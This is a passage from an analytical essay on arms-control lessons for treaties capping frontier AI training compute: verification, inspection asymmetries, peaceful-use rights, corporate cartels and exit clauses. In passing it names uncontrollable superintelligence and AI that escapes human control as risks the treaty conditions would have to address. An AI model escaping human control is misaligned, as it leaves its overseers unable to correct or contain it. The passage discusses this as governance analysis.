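Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. Few technologies have as many uses as AI, and military and civilian systems can share the same chips and models. In their later chapter, they suggest that retraining could convert a civilian system to military use within hours.

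Vaynman and Volpe's verdict is probably too strong for a compute cap. Their data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it includes no treaty on anything like an AI chip. They say that adding components would have strengthened their result, because no agreement limits them, but concede that governments had little reason to want one. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, though they record no attempt to limit them.

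The drafts that aim to prevent superintelligence also avoid the distinction between military and civilian use, on which the theory depends. They ban large training runs whether an army or a drug company carries them out, much as the American plan of 1946 would have made any national uranium mine illegal. This would make inspection easier, because inspectors would not have to guess a developer's purpose, but they would still have to distinguish training from running finished models, which can use the same chips.

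For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a commitment of this kind when they agreed to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Such rules can easily treat states as equals because nobody has to count or cut what each state has. But governments can respond only after someone has broken the rule, which may be too late if the violation involves a superintelligence.

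### Identical bans and equal totals

States can most easily agree to an identical ban when the strongest of them don't yet have what it prohibits and don't badly want it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned every party from putting nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had done so, and it contained no inspection system for satellites. Ground-based missiles could do much the same job, so neither superpower gave up much. American officials were also confident of catching a violation. A 1966 report that Vaynman and Volpe quote said it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

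A ban on superintelligence would meet part of this condition. Nobody has built one, so no government would have to destroy anything, and the treaty could use the same wording for the United States and China. But both countries expect enormous benefits from more capable AI, and the leader would be giving up a race it thinks it can win. The ban would be much easier to accept if both governments came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, because neither would then expect to gain from building one first.

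Equal totals work only if the unit being counted keeps its meaning over time. The negotiators in Washington could rank navies by battleship tonnage because battleships took years to build and served for about twenty. AI chips can also be counted, but the count goes out of date much sooner. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would rise about tenfold in that time. A ceiling that looked generous when talks opened could be far below the leading power's stock when they ended.

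A fixed training cap also loosens every year as better algorithms allow more capable models under the same limit. A treaty could lower the cap by formula to avoid annual renegotiation. But someone would have to measure algorithmic progress, and the companies that know most about it have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Parity in chips therefore carries over only with frequent recalculation, and the rule for recalculating could be harder to negotiate than the original cap.

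### Inspection when one side is ahead

Reciprocal inspection has worked when inspectors could detect a violation without learning much else. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the West German officials who worried about industrial espionage under the NPT also feared for their wider military secrets. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they had no bomb programme. For widely used weapons, governments have limited where inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry.

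Inspectors of AI laboratories could learn more from the leader than from the follower. Suppose State A's engineers know ten valuable training techniques and State B's know six, of which five are the same. If each side gives the other's inspectors full access, B learns five new techniques and A learns one. Both then know all eleven, and A has lost its lead in methods. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspection allows industrial espionage. They don't say that the side behind gains more from it, but this follows from their argument. American companies would therefore have good reason to resist even formally equal inspection terms.

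The country that is behind in AI also has secrets to protect. Inspectors might discover that its models are weaker than it claimed, or learn which data centres to attack in a war. The country could gain technically from mutual inspection and still refuse it for military reasons.

Hardware checks would reduce the one-way transfer of knowledge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, with automatic reports from chips, cloud records linked to verified customers, audits of large data centres and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. These checks could establish the size of a training run without revealing the training method, although a rival would still learn how much computation the leader's best models needed. The right to request challenge inspections may be less useful than it appears, since *Verifying International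 Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody had carried one out under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspection is also less common in arms control than the famous treaties suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

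- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can check what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- **No oversight:** the agreement provides none of these.

The largest group, about fifty agreements or nearly 40 per cent of the total, had no oversight. The study also found that governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

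These figures come from a two-day research event, and Wan and colleagues explain little about how they classified each treaty. Their examples of independent verification include SALT, which the superpowers checked with their own satellites. A raw count also gives a minor agreement the same weight as the NPT. Governments could sometimes detect cheating without formal oversight. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, for example, but foreign governments could watch the shipyards. The fall after the 1990s is harder to dismiss because it is so steep and fits the history of the treaties that collapsed.

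Wan and colleagues say that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, but also that the most durable systems arose when adversaries feared cheating they could not otherwise detect. The second explanation is more convincing, because governments that trusted each other would have little need for inspectors. It is also more encouraging for AI, because Washington and Beijing would not have to trust each other first.

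One proposal for autonomous weapons is to copy the campaign against cluster munitions, in which willing states set a deadline, allowed decisions by vote and went ahead without the great powers. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, none of them the United States, Russia or China. This method could help to stigmatise a weapon, but it would do little for a cap on AI training, because the United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

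### Peaceful use and later deadlines

A right to peaceful use works when suppliers can provide the benefit without also providing the dangerous capability. Article IV of the NPT was easiest to apply to reactors running on imported fuel, and it caused the most disputes over enrichment. In AI, running a finished model on monitored chips is probably comparable to operating such a reactor, and training a new model is comparable to enrichment. A treaty could safely guarantee the use of many existing models. If it also guaranteed a right to train, it would have to specify how large a training run the right covered, or it would lead to a dispute like the one over Iran's enrichment program.

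A right to use AI would be worth much more than the NPT's right to use nuclear energy. Nuclear energy is used mainly for electricity, which a country can generate in other ways. A country without good AI models might fall behind in medicine, education and most of its industries. Governments would therefore want a stronger guarantee than the NPT's "inalienable right", with stated quantities of computing power and a remedy if the supplier cut them off.

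Delayed deadlines helped developing countries join the ozone treaty because the extra years of CFC use did limited harm. The same concession in a ban on AI training could put the trailing country ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If both countries kept progressing at the same speed and China could stop a year later than the United States, it would finish five months ahead. The United States would not agree to that. A delay of a few weeks would be safer but would offer China little compensation.

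The parties could still phase in duties that don't affect who has the best model. A poorer country could have longer to register its chips or move small clusters into monitored buildings, with international money to pay for the work. To protect the ozone layer, governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, which mostly committed them to research, and agreed on binding limits in Montreal two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks AI is moving too fast for that order and would impose the limits at once, then use the following years to decide when to relax them.

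### Companies with a stake in the rules

Governments own nuclear weapons and keep them under guard, while private companies build the most capable AI. McNamara notes that the American military once developed technologies that civilians later adopted, but now depends much more on civilian innovation. A president who signed an AI treaty would therefore be making promises about technology that private companies own. Those companies could lobby against ratification or challenge the rules in court afterwards.

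In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware. Members would share the benefits and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. One precedent for voluntary participation is the American chemical industry, which supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies could have lost some $600 million a year if the convention had shut them out of regulated markets.

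AI companies might judge their interests differently from chemical companies, which could obey the convention and go on selling ordinary chemicals. A strict training cap would stop an AI laboratory from making its next product. A government that built a secret military system would also leave out the watermark, so auditors would have to examine unmarked systems, which would again risk exposing secrets.

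A cartel would also revive the complaint about two classes of state. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose exporting members barred India from sensitive nuclear trade until 2008. If companies had their own seats, American interests might be represented by the government and several laboratories, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was negotiating against all of them. Giving companies an advisory role would reduce this imbalance.

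The cartel's proponents acknowledge a further limit in a note in Kreps and colleagues. The cartel can work only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long, a secret lead brings only a modest advantage, and the rules don't expose companies' strategic information. Those conditions may hold for AI in drones or ships, but they would fail for a system that gave its owner a decisive advantage, the case that most worries supporters of a superintelligence treaty.

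### How an agreement ends

Finke surveyed eight treaties or pairs of treaties, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol with its parent convention. None named specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly covered a single state leaving before the treaty had achieved its purpose. This gap is serious for AI because a permanent limit could deny everyone the benefits of a technology that had become safe.

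Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement capping training compute. He proposes that the cap last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. He is wary of simple tests, such as a period without AI accidents, because someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause one on purpose.

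A state could also leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so the parties would have time to respond before the outsider was ready. Only about 28 per cent of the agreements in a collection of 86 international agreements had shorter notice periods.

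Exit terms directly affect a weaker party's fear of being locked into inferiority, which Finke doesn't discuss. Suppose State A has 7 million chips and State B has 1 million. Without a treaty, A's stock would grow by 50 per cent a year and B's would double, so B would catch up in just under seven years. A permanent freeze would prevent that, while a five-year freeze would postpone it to about year twelve. B's leaders could present the five-year freeze at home as a delay. But if A's stock were growing faster than B's, a freeze would keep B from falling further behind, and B's leaders might want it to last.

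A treaty with no exit clause would be the hardest for B to accept. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party normally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Article 62 also permits withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. If a later government of B wanted to leave, it would have to rely on a legal argument that A would certainly dispute.

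An equal right to leave would help A more than B, though. With seven times as many chips, A could complete a very large training run much sooner than B after the limits lapsed. Four months' warning would not close that gap, because B could not obtain another 6 million chips in that time. B would want a short notice period for its own departure and a long one for A's. The treaty could address this by requiring longer notice from the party with more chips. That rule would be formally unequal, but it would burden the stronger side.

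The end of the five-year term creates a similar difficulty. If renewing the cap requires everyone's agreement, the country more prepared to race can demand concessions for its consent. If the cap continues until everyone agrees to end it, the country that benefits from the freeze can keep it in place. The non-nuclear states lost most of their leverage when they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, whereas Japan left the Washington treaty on the first date it could. An AI treaty could reduce the stakes by automatically extending the cap for a short fixed period while the parties negotiated. Finke's two-year extension would also keep the cap in place during negotiations, but only with the parties' consent.

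How much B fears a long treaty term also depends on what it thinks A could do with a lead. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that even a country with a huge advantage in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Chinese leaders believed him, American superiority in AI would threaten their influence and prosperity more than their survival, and they could wait longer for equality. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. A government that expected AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent would want to leave well before the five years were over.
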